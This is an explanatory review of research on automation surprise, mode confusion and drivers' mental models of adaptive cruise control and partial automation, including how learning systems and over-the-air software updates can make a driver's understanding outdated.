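# Automation surprise and lost mode awareness in driver-assistance systems that learn

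## Modes, mental models and the ways a driver-assistance system changes

A driver-assistance system does part of the work of driving, such as holding a speed or keeping the car in its lane, while the driver stays responsible for the car. The most familiar one is probably adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds the speed the driver sets or, behind a slower vehicle, keeps a chosen gap. Suppose a driver using ACC follows a lorry along a motorway and then takes an exit. The lorry carries straight on, the sensors detect nothing ahead, and the car accelerates towards its set speed just before the bend of the exit ramp. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, give a case of this kind as an example of an automation surprise, in which an automated system acts, or fails to act, in a way its user did not expect.

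Nothing in that car is broken. The ACC followed its rule, but the driver expected a different one. Researchers have studied such events for more than thirty years, first in aircraft and later in cars, and for most of that time they could assume that the rule stayed the same. Some driver-assistance systems now change after the customer has bought the car. A few adapt to how their owner drives, and others receive new software that the manufacturer has trained on data from many cars. It is hard to see what these changes add to the older problem without first knowing its vocabulary.

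### Mode and mode error

A mode is a state in which a system follows one set of rules, so the same input or situation can bring a different response in another mode. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, illustrate this with a remote control that operates both a television and a video recorder. A viewer who has just started a tape presses the mute button to take a phone call, and nothing happens because the remote is still in video-recorder mode and muting is a television command. This is a mode error, an action that would be right in the mode the user assumes but is wrong in the active mode.

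Degani experienced a more dangerous version of this in his own car, which had ordinary cruise control with no gap-keeping. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, he set it to 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten the cruise control, and no light on the dashboard showed that it was on. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow down on the ramp before the junction at the end. Just below 40 miles per hour, the cruise control took over again. He lost control as the car sped into the junction, which happened to be empty.

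Andre and Degani then took the system apart on paper. They describe five combinations of what the machine and the driver are doing:

1. The cruise control is off.
2. It is on, with no speed stored.
3. It has a stored speed but stands idle, because the driver has touched the brake.
4. It is engaged while the driver's foot on the accelerator overrides it. (An override is a pedal or steering input that suspends part or all of the automation.)
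5. It is active and holds the speed by itself.

The driver causes every change between these states except one. When an overriding driver lets the car slow to the stored speed, the system goes from the fourth state to the fifth without a command. The switches also look the same in the second and fourth states, so a driver who glances at them on the ramp cannot tell whether the car will keep slowing or speed up. Andre and Degani point out that this holds even for someone with a complete and accurate understanding of the system, unless the design relies on the driver's memory, which they think it should not do.

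### Awareness, confusion and surprise

The driver on that ramp needs two kinds of knowledge. One is a mental model, the driver's working idea of what the system does, when it works and when it fails. The other is knowledge of which mode is active now. Mode awareness, the driver's correct knowledge of which mode is active, what it does and what it leaves to the driver, requires both. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, follow earlier work by Kurpiers and colleagues in making the same distinction between knowing a system's modes in general and knowing the active one. They also report that definitions of mode awareness differ a good deal from study to study, and that they know of no standard way to measure it.

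Mode confusion occurs when the driver is wrong about which mode the system is in or what that mode can do. It is a state of mind, whereas a mode error is an action, and a driver can be confused for a long time without making an error. Degani was confused for most of ten miles, but his confusion had no effect during that time because his foot was on the accelerator and the car would have behaved the same with the cruise control off.

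A wrong action does not prove mode confusion either. Plum and Shi describe a driver who answers a text message from a spouse while using a system that demands constant supervision. The driver may believe that the car is in a more capable mode, or may know which mode is active and have decided that the message matters more, which is misuse rather than mode confusion. A confused driver can also do the right thing by luck, or because the display happened to prompt it. Anyone who infers mode awareness from behaviour alone, as a fair number of experiments do, has to rule out these cases.

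Surprise is a separate concept, which Carsten and Martens limit to mismatches that the driver notices, although they mention an argument from aviation that a surprise can exist before the pilot becomes aware of it. They divide surprises into the absence of an expected action, such as a car that stays put when the queue ahead moves off, and the presence of an unexpected one, such as the acceleration on the exit ramp. They consider the first kind mostly harmless and say designers should always avoid the second. This fits their examples but seems too simple as a general rule, because a car's failure to brake for a stationary vehicle is also the absence of an expected action.

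A car can surprise people even when it is driving correctly in a mode they understand. For *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove 20 people along Dutch motorways in the back of a car, with the human driver hidden behind a partition. The passengers watched videos, and the researchers asked them to imagine that the car was driving itself. The car had only one mode and the passengers had no working controls. The hidden driver drove normally apart from some scripted manoeuvres, such as lane changes and a sudden slowing near a speed camera. In interviews afterwards, participants still described moments of surprise. The study was small and its participants had no duty to supervise, so it does not show how often this happens to drivers who are watching the road.

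Dong and colleagues connect this to a disagreement in the research. Some researchers see a surprise as a preventable error, caused by inattention or excessive trust, that better training or a clearer display would fix. Others see it as an ordinary interruption, after which people work out what the system was doing and revise their expectations. The two views are compatible for a system that stays the same, because each revision brings the driver's expectations closer to how the system behaves. It is less clear whether that still holds for a system that changes.

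### The cockpit studies

Most of this vocabulary came to cars from aviation. The idea of a mode error is older and came from work on simple computer devices such as word processors, which did nothing until somebody pressed a key. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this idea no longer covered what went wrong in modern airliners. They examined the flight management system, a computer that pilots can program to fly the aircraft from takeoff through landing. It offered at least five ways to change altitude, and it could change mode without an instruction, for instance on reaching a target altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. A word processor's user has to do something wrong before anything bad happens, but a user of automation that acts by itself can also fail by not noticing when to step in.

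Sarter and Woods collected pilots' accounts of surprises, watched pilots retrain for the new cockpits, and then put 20 airline pilots through a simulator scenario full of awkward events. During an aborted takeoff, 65 per cent of the pilots did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. In the debriefing, 15 per cent of these pilots could describe the active modes correctly, so they had the knowledge but could not use it during the takeoff. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of the four said he had just followed the standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing.

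Sarter and Woods attributed the trouble to faulty mental models and displays that poorly conveyed what the automation was doing. They also cited three questions that the aviation researcher Earl Wiener considered the most common on a highly automated flight deck: what the system is doing now, why, and what it will do next. They added a fourth question, how the crew got into that mode.

Five years later, Woods and Sarter (1998) gave a more general account in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. A surprise begins with a gap between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it will actually do. The crew seldom notices the gap from the displays and usually discovers it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying straight through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover. Woods and Sarter concluded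 that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model has gaps, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

All three conditions turn up in cars. Pilots are trained when they move to a new type of aircraft and at intervals afterwards, but most people who buy a car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) get no such training. Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026), in *I don't know if I use it*, re-analysed a survey of 838 licensed drivers and found that 6.4 per cent could not say whether they use ACC and 3.7 per cent could not say whether they use lane-keeping assistance. These shares are small, but they leave out drivers who are confidently wrong about their car's equipment.

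### Level 2 and Level 3

Manufacturers and regulators classify driving automation by the levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body, and two of those levels matter here. At Level 2, or partial automation, the system steers and controls speed continuously, but the driver must supervise it all the time and step in when needed without waiting for a warning. ACC alone is Level 1 because it leaves the steering to the driver. At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task under defined conditions, and the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the system issues a request.

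This greatly changes the driver's duties, but the drive can feel much the same because the car steers itself in both cases. Some Level 2 systems let the driver let go of the wheel but still require supervision. Plum and Shi note that all these modes are on sale to the general public, sometimes in the same vehicle. Carsten and Martens call the distinction tenuous and doubt that telling drivers the level number would help much, because it leaves out what they would want to know, such as whether the car can change lanes or handle a roundabout. The typical danger at Level 2 is overreliance, or trusting the system with more than it can do, which usually shows as reduced attention to the road.

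A system's automation level is also a poor guide to whether its behavior has changed. Two versions of a Level 2 system can differ in how late they brake or which bends they can steer through.

### Fixed systems, on-board learning and fleet learning

A system can behave differently from one day to the next without having learned anything. An ACC set to a two-second gap follows at about 56 metres at 100 km/h and about 28 metres at 50 km/h, so the driver sees the distance halve although the rule is the same. Carsten and Martens describe a subtler case, in which a car with lane-keeping may fail in a motorway bend that the same software handled well on an earlier trip, because on that trip a vehicle ahead had slowed for the bend and the assisted car had slowed with it.

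Some notation keeps the cases apart. Let *s* be the traffic situation, *m* the active mode and *θ* the stored values that the rules use, such as the preferred gap. The system's response *r* is then

*r* = *f*<sub>*m*</sub>(*s*, *θ*)

where *f*<sub>*m*</sub> stands for the rules of mode *m*. In a fixed system *s* changes constantly and *m* changes now and then, while the rules stay as the factory made them and *θ* changes only when the driver picks another setting. A mode error comes from a wrong belief about *m*. A driver can also be right about *m* and wrong about *f* or *θ*, and this is where learning comes in.

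In on-board learning, the system in one car adjusts its behaviour to the way that car is driven. The simplest form changes *θ*. If the owner usually follows at 1.4 seconds when driving by hand, a learning ACC may shorten its own gap from two seconds towards 1.4. At 100 km/h, the full change would bring the car about 17 metres closer to the vehicle ahead. Hyundai, Kia and Genesis sell a cruise control that learns its driver's style in this general way.

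Fleet learning means training new software on data from many cars, then sending that software to each car as an update. Tesla, for instance, trains its driver-assistance software on data from its customers' cars. The update commonly travels over the air, by radio link and without a workshop visit, and it can replace *f* altogether. Engineers train, test and freeze the software outside the car before they release it. It does not learn on the road, and it behaves as a fixed system until the next version arrives.

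| | On-board learning | Fleet learning |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | Whoever drives this one car | Drivers of many cars, mostly strangers to one another |
| How fast behaviour changes | In small steps, during use | Not at all between updates, then all at once |
| A moment for telling the driver | None, unless the manufacturer creates one | The installation of the update |
| Do cars of one model behave alike? | No, they drift apart | Yes, if they have the same version and equipment |

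The row about telling the driver probably matters most for mode awareness. An update has a date and a version number, and a manufacturer can attach a notice to it, though the notice may be unhelpful or go unread. On-board learning has no such date. The gap shrinks by a few hundredths of a second on one trip and a few more on the next, and each change is too small to be worth a message. Woods and Sarter report a remark from the cockpit that "changes can creep in" unless the pilot stares at the display. The remark was about modes, but it also describes on-board learning well.

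The last row bears on where drivers can get help. If all cars of a model behave alike, the manual, a magazine test or a neighbour with the same car can correct a driver's wrong belief. With on-board learning, the neighbour's car behaves differently. The driver's own car may also behave differently after somebody else has driven it for a month, unless the system keeps a separate record for each driver. Fleet learning keeps the cars alike, but a fault in a new version reaches every car that installs it.

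Engineers can also test a frozen version before release as they would any other software, but they cannot test every state that a learning car might reach once it is in use. An obvious remedy is to let the system adjust only a few values within fixed limits. This also limits how wrong the driver can be about the car's behavior. A driver who expects a two-second gap and gets 1.4 seconds has made a smaller mistake than one who expects the car to stop at red lights when it doesn't.

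An update need not involve learning. If a programmer rewrites a braking rule by hand and sends it out over the air, the driver faces the same problem as with a retrained neural network. The main difference with fleet learning is that the change may be hard to describe. A programmer can state which rule changed, but a network trained on new data may behave differently in many situations at once, including some its developers never looked at.

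### When a correct mental model becomes wrong

Drivers learn what their system does mainly by using it. Following older work by Rudin-Brown and Noy, Mohammad and colleagues describe a loop in which the driver's mental model guides how they use the system, and the performance they observe then affects both their trust and the model. The survey by Mohammad and colleagues is loosely consistent with this. Drivers who cover less than 5,000 km a year, or who do not own a car, were over-represented among those unsure whether they use a given system, and the researchers suggest that these drivers have had fewer chances to learn by trial and error. The researchers surveyed drivers at only one point in time, so they could not observe anyone's mental model forming.

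The loop works because past behaviour is evidence of future behaviour. A driver whose car has taken the same bend well fifty times has good grounds to expect it to do so again, and will tend to watch that bend less closely. Carsten and Martens state that the more reliable a system seems to the driver, the less attention the driver pays and the worse the effect when the system does fail. If the software changes overnight, before the fifty-first time, the driver's mental model becomes wrong even though the driver has pressed nothing, forgotten nothing and misread no display. Because the old version worked well, the driver is also paying less of the attention that might have caught the difference.

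Banks and Stanton, cited by Dong and colleagues, argue that experienced users may be more prone to automation surprise than novices because their mental models are stronger. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but if it holds, the drivers who knew the previous version best would be the most prone to surprise after an update.

Changes to a driver-assistance system are usually meant as improvements, and a version that brakes in good time where the old one didn't is safer even for a driver who hasn't heard about the change. A cruise control that copies its owner's habits might also cause fewer surprises than a factory setting, since it does what the owner would have done. Slow change may give drivers time to update their mental models. The strength of these arguments depends on whether the system becomes more or less capable. A driver with an outdated model errs towards caution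 where the system has improved, but towards overreliance where it has become worse, even if that is only in one kind of bend and the system is better on average.

Even a driver who notices something odd has trouble interpreting it. If the car brakes later behind a queue than it used to, the cause could be a fixed rule applied to a slightly different situation, another mode, a learned shift in *θ*, or last night's update, and these can look identical from the driver's seat. Andre and Degani held that to anticipate a machine's behavior, a person needs an accurate model of its states and transitions, a view of the events that trigger the transitions, and a way to keep track of the current state. They could treat the model as something a person acquires once, but with a system that learns, the driver also has to keep the model up to date.

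## What drivers learn about a cruise control that stays the same

A driver can only keep a mental model up to date if it was sound in the first place. ACC is a good test of whether drivers form a sound model, because researchers have followed new users for hours, weeks and months while the system stayed the same. Drivers in these studies learned the everyday functions early. They were slower to learn where the system fails, and they tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered.

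### Knowing that the function is there

To learn what ACC does, a driver first has to know that the car has it. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 people in the United States who owned or leased a car of model year 2021 or later. They included only versions of cars that have ACC and lane-keeping assistance as standard equipment, according to a Consumer Reports catalogue, so anyone who said their car lacked either feature was very probably wrong. 17.1 per cent said their car did not have ACC, and 29.4 per cent said it did not have lane keeping. Yet slightly more respondents were very or fully confident of their answer about lane keeping (77.5 per cent) than of their answer about ACC (73.4 per cent).

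People who had used their car for longer were more confident of their answers but not detectably more accurate. Accuracy depended far more on the age of the car. In the researchers' statistical model, the share of correct answers about lane keeping rises from about 61 per cent for 2021 cars to over 90 per cent for 2025 cars. The researchers tentatively attribute this to clearer displays and more standardised systems. Most people who were both right and confident said they had used the function, but this is weak evidence that use teaches drivers anything beyond the fact that the function exists.

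The survey could only identify drivers who had overlooked a function, not those who think their car has a function it lacks, who may well be in more danger. The respondents also came from an online panel, and Mohammad, Kim and colleagues suspect that car owners in general know less than these respondents.

Other owners know about the function and leave it alone. Novakazi, Orlovska and colleagues (2020), in *Stepping over the Threshold*, logged data from 132 Volvos for seven months. All the cars had the same versions of ACC and Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system. Ten of the drivers switched the systems on no more than four times, so they had hardly any chance to learn by trial and error.

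### The first few hours

Drivers who do use ACC learn quickly at first. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, gave 15 drivers with no ACC experience the owner's manual to read and then had them drive the same route ten times within two months. Learning, trust and acceptance all followed the power law of learning, a pattern that psychologists know from the practice of many skills. In its usual form, the difficulty *D* that remains at the *n*th attempt is

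*D*(*n*) = *a* · *n*<sup>−*b*</sup>

where *a* is the difficulty at the first attempt and *b* sets the pace of learning. Each doubling of practice removes the same proportion of what remains. The step from the first drive to the second therefore brings as large a proportional gain as the five drives from the fifth to the tenth.

In the experiment, the learning curves levelled off after the fifth drive, when the participants had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours. This is probably a best case, because all the participants had read the manual, whereas Novakazi and colleagues cite surveys in which drivers preferred to learn as they went. The participants also drove through the same bends and junctions every time, so the curves describe learning to use ACC on one route.

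### Six months of ownership

Owners use ACC on more varied roads. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) recruited 39 drivers who had bought their first car with ACC within the previous six weeks. The researchers, from the University of Iowa and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, tested the owners' knowledge of ACC six times over about six months. They dropped two drivers who repeatedly failed to report their mileage and analysed the results of the other 37.

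The test had eight questions on functions, such as whether ACC steers the car, and 15 on limits, such as whether it reliably detects a motorcycle that is not in the middle of the lane. For the true-or-false questions, the owners also rated how confident they were. The mean results, in per cent, were as follows:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 68.6 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 70.6 | 74.9 |
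| Functions | 89.5 | 88.5 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| Limits | 57.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Confidence | 70.6 | 72.6 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 84.1 |

The owners knew the functions from the start, so they had little left to learn about them. Their scores on limits rose by about eight points, seven of them in the first four weeks, but they still got a third of those answers wrong after six months. Even that result slightly overstates their knowledge, because 12 of the 15 questions on limits were true-or-false. Someone who guessed those and failed the three open questions would still average 40 per cent. The gains on limits and on the test as a whole fell short of conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.07 and 0.08).

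The rise in confidence was much clearer (*p* < 0.001), and it continued after the first month, when the test scores had levelled off. Only the trends in the two percentages can be compared directly, because the lowest confidence rating, "no confidence", counted as 25 per cent rather than zero.

Carney and colleagues then grouped the owners by their final test scores and confidence. Eighteen of the 37 understood ACC well, though eight of those were rather unsure of their knowledge. Seven scored poorly and had relatively low confidence. The largest group, with 12 owners, averaged 67.0 per cent on the test but 89.8 per cent on confidence, almost as high as the 93.6 per cent averaged by owners who were both knowledgeable and confident. Since the first week, the 12 owners' average confidence had risen by 18.5 points, while their average test score had fallen by 3.6.

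Some of that decline may be an artefact of how the researchers formed the groups. They used scores from the last test, so an owner who happened to do badly that day was more likely to land in a low-scoring group and appear to have got worse. Still, after six months, about a third of the owners were very confident but answered about a third of the questions wrong.

### Limits that drivers never meet

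Drivers can grow more confident in ACC without understanding it better, because a simple mental model and a complete one lead to the same predictions on an ordinary trip. One driver believes that ACC brakes for anything ahead, and another knows that it may miss a stationary car. Both expect it to slow down behind a moving lorry, and it does, so each such trip seems to prove both drivers right. Only a stationary car in the lane would show the difference, and even then the first driver would learn nothing if they braked early out of habit.

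Such occasions can be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a limit shows up on average once in 500 trips and that a driver makes 250 trips in six months. The chance that the driver never meets the limit in that time is (1 − 1/500)<sup>250</sup>, or about 61 per cent, so most such drivers would have no evidence of it from their own experience.

A manual can fill the gap by telling drivers about the limit in advance, but Beggiato and Krems (2013) found that this knowledge does not last well. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes the experiment. Fifty-one people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, all with an identical ACC. They differed only in what they had read beforehand, with 17 people in each group:

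- One group got a correct description.
- One got an idealised description that left out the problems they would meet.
- One got a description with extra problems that never occurred.

As drivers used the cruise control, the mental models of all three groups moved towards that of the correctly informed drivers. Drivers tended to forget the invented problems because nothing on the road reminded them.

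The drivers also had a secondary visual task, and Beggiato used their pace on it as a measure of awareness, since a driver who expects trouble should pause it. The correctly informed drivers paused when a situation came up that ACC might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description began to do so only after they had met the problem once. Those who had read about invented problems were already less cautious on their second drive.

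In that last group, forgetting made the mental model more accurate, since the warnings were false. But a driver who has not yet encountered a problem cannot tell whether the warning about it is false or the problem is just rare. The 15 drivers in the on-road study had read a real manual about a real car, and the limits they did not encounter on their route tended to fade from their mental models too. Beggiato and colleagues therefore recommended reminding drivers of the limits from time to time.

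### What a rare failure teaches

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023) describes a test of whether drivers learn more about ACC's limits from unusual events than from ordinary ones. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) Sixteen people who had never used ACC drove a simulator in four sessions about a week apart. Each session included five events that could take ACC to its limits. Some participants met only routine events, such as a slow vehicle ahead, while others also met rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes.

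Both groups understood ACC better after each session, but the group that had encountered rare events was ahead throughout. The other group needed all four sessions to reach the level that the rare-events group had reached after one. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were 16 participants, and the comparison is based on questionnaire answers rather than driving.

Novakazi and colleagues came to a similar view from interviews with 12 of the Volvo drivers. The drivers' understanding changed when a situation contradicted what they expected, rather than simply improving with time. All 12 worked for Volvo, though none on these systems. Other customers may be more likely to give up on the system after a bad experience, and so learn nothing more about it.

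A larger experiment, in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich, tested what drivers do when the system fails. In it, 45 people took five 25-minute city drives, a day or two apart, with a partial automation system. For 22 of them the system worked perfectly until the last drive. For the other 23 it reached a limit five times on every drive, for instance at certain left turns, and warned them four seconds before switching itself off. Near the end of the fifth drive, the system failed without warning for everyone. The car kept driving towards a construction barrier in its lane, without slowing for a 10 km/h speed limit sign in front of the barrier.

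| | System perfect until then | System with announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 |
| Stepped in only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Of these, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barrier | 2 | 1 |

The drivers who had encountered the system's limits reacted significantly faster. They had also trusted the system less and spent more of their time looking at the instrument display. The experience could have had the opposite effect, because they had had 25 chances to learn that the system announces its limits and might have simply waited for the next warning.

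Construction barriers were not among the limits they had practised, so they had probably learned more generally that the system has gaps and that they might have to take over. The researchers measured trust and glances rather than knowledge, so a better mental model is only one possible explanation. The two halves of the experiment also took place about half a year apart with separately recruited participants, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Three drivers hit a barrier that an attentive driver had almost six seconds to avoid, even though a driver-monitoring system warned people who looked away from the road for more than five seconds.

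### How familiarity changes the error

Experience may also change the kind of mistake a driver makes. In *Discovering driver-vehicle coordination problems in future automated control systems*, Banks and Stanton (2015) asked two drivers to think aloud while using a prototype that steered and controlled speed on a 16-mile (26 km) stretch of English main road. One had driven with it for some hours during the previous week, and the other was using it for the first time.

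The newcomer kept asking the expert in the passenger seat what the system was doing. At one point the newcomer missed the lines on the display that showed the system's state and thought it was on when it was off. Banks and Stanton call this a mode error, although mode confusion fits better, since the driver took no wrong action before the expert pointed it out. The experienced driver was at ease until the car did something unexpected, then became anxious and resolved to stay in control. Self-reported stress rose over the drive for the experienced driver and fell for the newcomer.

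Banks and Stanton argue from these two drives that experienced drivers are more prone to automation surprise. They add that newcomers can treat an odd event as one more thing to learn, and they expect mode errors to become rarer with practice.

Two drivers are too few to establish any of this, and these two differed in more than their experience and did not meet the same events. The claim about mode errors is also hard to reconcile with Degani's lapse in his own car, which came from a dashboard that gave no reminder of the active mode, a problem that practice does not fix. The claim about surprise fits better with Beggiato's results. Drivers who had read an idealised description of ACC met failures that contradicted it, and their trust in the system fell steadily over the three drives. Correctly informed drivers met the same failures and came to trust it more.

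### Whether experience is enough

It is reasonable to think that drivers can simply learn as they go. In Beggiato's simulator, wrong mental models moved towards the correct one. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared ACC users with non-users and also found that the mental model became more accurate after experience. They found that the users' mental model influenced how they reacted when ACC failed, but their trust in it did not. Beggiato calls trial and error insufficient because it undermines trust and acceptance, but he does not claim that drivers never learn.

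A harder test is whether owners who taught themselves to use ACC react well when it fails. After Carney and colleagues had followed new owners for six months, 27 of them drove a simulator for about 40 minutes. In one event, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle, but the ACC did not respond to it and accelerated to 70 miles per hour (113 km/h). The researchers also analysed two other events, a work zone and a vehicle that had drifted towards the edge of the lane. They compared the owners with two groups from an earlier experiment. One group had almost no training and a weak mental model of ACC, and the other had a strong model after a short but thorough introduction.

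On the knowledge test, the owners came out between these two groups. Their reactions depended on the event:

- With the drifting vehicle, they braked or steered about as early as the well-informed group and earlier than the poorly informed one.
- With the motorcycle, they were slower than the well-informed group.
- At the work zone, their times did not differ significantly from those of either group.

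Six months of ownership apparently helped drivers, but less than one good introduction did. Even that benefit is uncertain, because the owners did not drive the simulator at the start and may have reacted just as well then. Carney and colleagues found that higher test scores went with faster reactions when they pooled all three groups, but not among the owners alone. They attribute this to the small number of owners, which is plausible, but the pooled result could also reflect other differences between trained and untrained drivers.

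Drivers learn best from experience when the car responds the same way every time. *Finding windows of opportunity*, a paper from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, gives an example from partial automation with reminders to pay attention. Over time, drivers learned to answer the reminders faster, so the warnings escalated less often. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. Their knowledge of how the reminders worked was useful, but it was a poor substitute for watching the road.

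The evidence is against relying on experience alone, mainly because of ACC's rare limits. Drivers learn ACC's everyday behavior without much help, but what they learn about its failures depends on which ones they happen to encounter, and their confidence is a poor guide to what they have missed. One advantage of an unchanged system is that a limit the driver has already encountered will still be there next time.

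## What happens after a software update: two sets of experiments

A software update can change a car's limits. It may fix some failures but introduce others in situations the old version handled. Researchers at the University of Iowa used a driving simulator to test what drivers understand after an update. A second group, from Microsoft Research and the universities of Washington and Michigan, studied the problem with an online game unrelated to cars. They also devised a measure of how much of the old version's correct behaviour an update preserves.

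### New functions for drivers who know the old system

Some updates add a function that the driver has never used. In a University of Iowa dissertation, *Driver’s mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) studied how trying a new function affected drivers' understanding of it and their confidence in that understanding.

The effect differed between the two functions. Drivers who had experienced the collision system, which warns the driver or intervenes when a crash threatens, were more confident that they understood it but did not understand it better. Experience with the other function, which helped with controlling the car, was associated with better understanding but not necessarily with more confidence.

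This may have to do with how often the two functions act. A collision system does nothing on almost every trip. A driver who sees it brake for one pedestrian learns that it works, but not which pedestrians it would miss. Control assistance usually acts far more often, so the driver sees it act many times even on a short drive, and some of those actions may be clumsy enough to limit the driver's confidence. Kim's results fit this explanation but do not test it.

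Higher confidence without better understanding is the more worrying outcome. In the study by Carney and colleagues, about a third of new ACC owners were very confident and often wrong after six months, and trying the collision system for the first time seems to have a similar effect. But Kim measured understanding and self-reported confidence, so it is unclear whether these drivers would have watched the road less.

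Toyota has worked with the University of Iowa on simulator studies of updates. According to StatePoint's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology*, a syndicated article that gives the company's account, drivers do not necessarily need education about updates to functions that require nothing from them, such as automatic emergency braking. For other updates, they may need a description of what the system does or an explanation of their own responsibility while using it.

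That seems reasonable as long as nobody relies on the background function, but drivers do not always distinguish between the functions. Iowa researchers also interviewed and surveyed motorists who had been in a crash or near-crash in a car with driver assistance. *ADAS Projects*, a summary of the university's work, reports that these motorists often described forward collision warnings as part of ACC. A driver who believes this and hears that the car now detects pedestrians could easily conclude that the cruise control will stop for them.

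In a second study, Kim examined how knowledge of one system carries over to another. Features that the two systems shared were associated with better understanding of the new system, while features that contradicted the old system were associated with difficulty. Suppose the old ACC stayed stopped behind a queue until the driver pressed a button, and the new one moves off by itself. Drivers used to the old system have to stop expecting the car to wait, as well as learn the new behaviour as a novice would. The finding fits Banks and Stanton's argument that experienced drivers are more prone to automation surprise, but it is an association between features and understanding, not a comparison of experienced drivers with novices.

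If contradictions cause trouble, a manufacturer needs a way to measure how much an update has changed. In *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2023) represented an ACC system before and after an update as a network of components and calculated how strongly each component was connected to the others. The strength of the connections changed as the system became more complex, and again when they added the driver as another component. They suggest using such comparisons to decide which updates call for extra education.

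The method suits an update that adds a function or gives the driver a new task. It would probably miss the change if a retrained neural network kept the same inputs, outputs and controls but braked later in the rain, because the diagram would look the same.

### Volvo drivers before and after two updates

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports a field study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that at first looks like a test of updates on real roads. In the study, 29 people in the Boston area each drove one of two Volvo S90s for four weeks. The cars had ACC and Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system. Dealers updated the cars' software during routine maintenance in June 2017 and July 2018, without any request from the researchers. Ten people drove before both updates, ten between them and nine after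 both.

The researchers had trouble finding out what the updates did. The dealer's paperwork confirmed the 2017 update but gave little detail. A researcher who knew both cars drove them along a familiar route of about 60 miles (97 km) and noticed that the steering assistance now kept working in tunnels, in curves and past exits, where it used to drop out. The 2018 update made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. In November 2023, Volvo representatives described another change that was not in the researcher's notes. The system now let drivers steer more by hand before it suspended its own steering. An ordinary owner would have had little chance of discovering these changes alone.

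Reagan and colleagues used video to estimate how often the drivers were busy with a phone, the car's controls, food, grooming or similar tasks. The percentages below are shares of driving time on motorways and similar roads.

| | Before both updates | Between the updates | After both updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist | 2.6 | 3.0 | 25.9 |
| Busy with other tasks, Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
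| Busy with other tasks, Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Busy with other tasks, no automation, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Busy with other tasks, no automation, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |

The nine drivers who started after both updates were distracted from the start, while the earlier drivers took a couple of weeks to become distracted. The better software may not be the reason, because the groups also differed in other ways. The researchers' introduction stressed the system's limits to the earlier drivers and its benefits to the last nine. They also recruited the last nine by different criteria, and those nine drove more than twice as many hours as either earlier group.

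The group that drove before the updates and the group that drove between them are easier to compare, since they had the same training and met the same recruitment criteria. They behaved much alike, and the difference in how much they used the automation was not statistically significant. But the 24.7 per cent figure is based on only ten people and about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist, so a chance variation in one driver's behaviour could have changed it.

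The clearest sign that an update may have affected drivers is how long they let go of the wheel. With Pilot Assist on, the average hands-off spell in weeks 3 and 4 lasted 11.1 seconds before the updates and 3.8 seconds after both. Reagan and colleagues think the updates probably contributed, which makes sense given the stronger warnings. But the drivers between the updates hardly ever let go of the wheel, even though they did not have those warnings.

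The study has a more basic limitation as a test of outdated mental models, because nobody drove the old version and then the new one. Each person learned a single version over four weeks and then returned the car, so none of them brought expectations from the old version to the new one. Reagan and colleagues say that separating the influences on automation use would require data beyond the scope of their study. A direct test would follow the same drivers through an update and compare them with similar drivers whose cars kept the old software.

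### Measuring update compatibility

Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a diagnostic program. The program is 95 per cent accurate, and the doctor has found it most helpful with older patients. An update raises its overall accuracy to 98 per cent but introduces new mistakes on older patients. The doctor doesn't know this, keeps trusting the program with those patients, and may make worse decisions than before the update.

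Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, turned this into a quantity. Update compatibility is the share of situations the old version handled correctly that the new version also handles correctly:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

*C* ranges from 1, when the new version makes no new errors, to 0, when it fails in every case the old version got right. Improvements don't affect the score, so a version that fixes a hundred old failures and adds no new ones scores the same as one that changes nothing.

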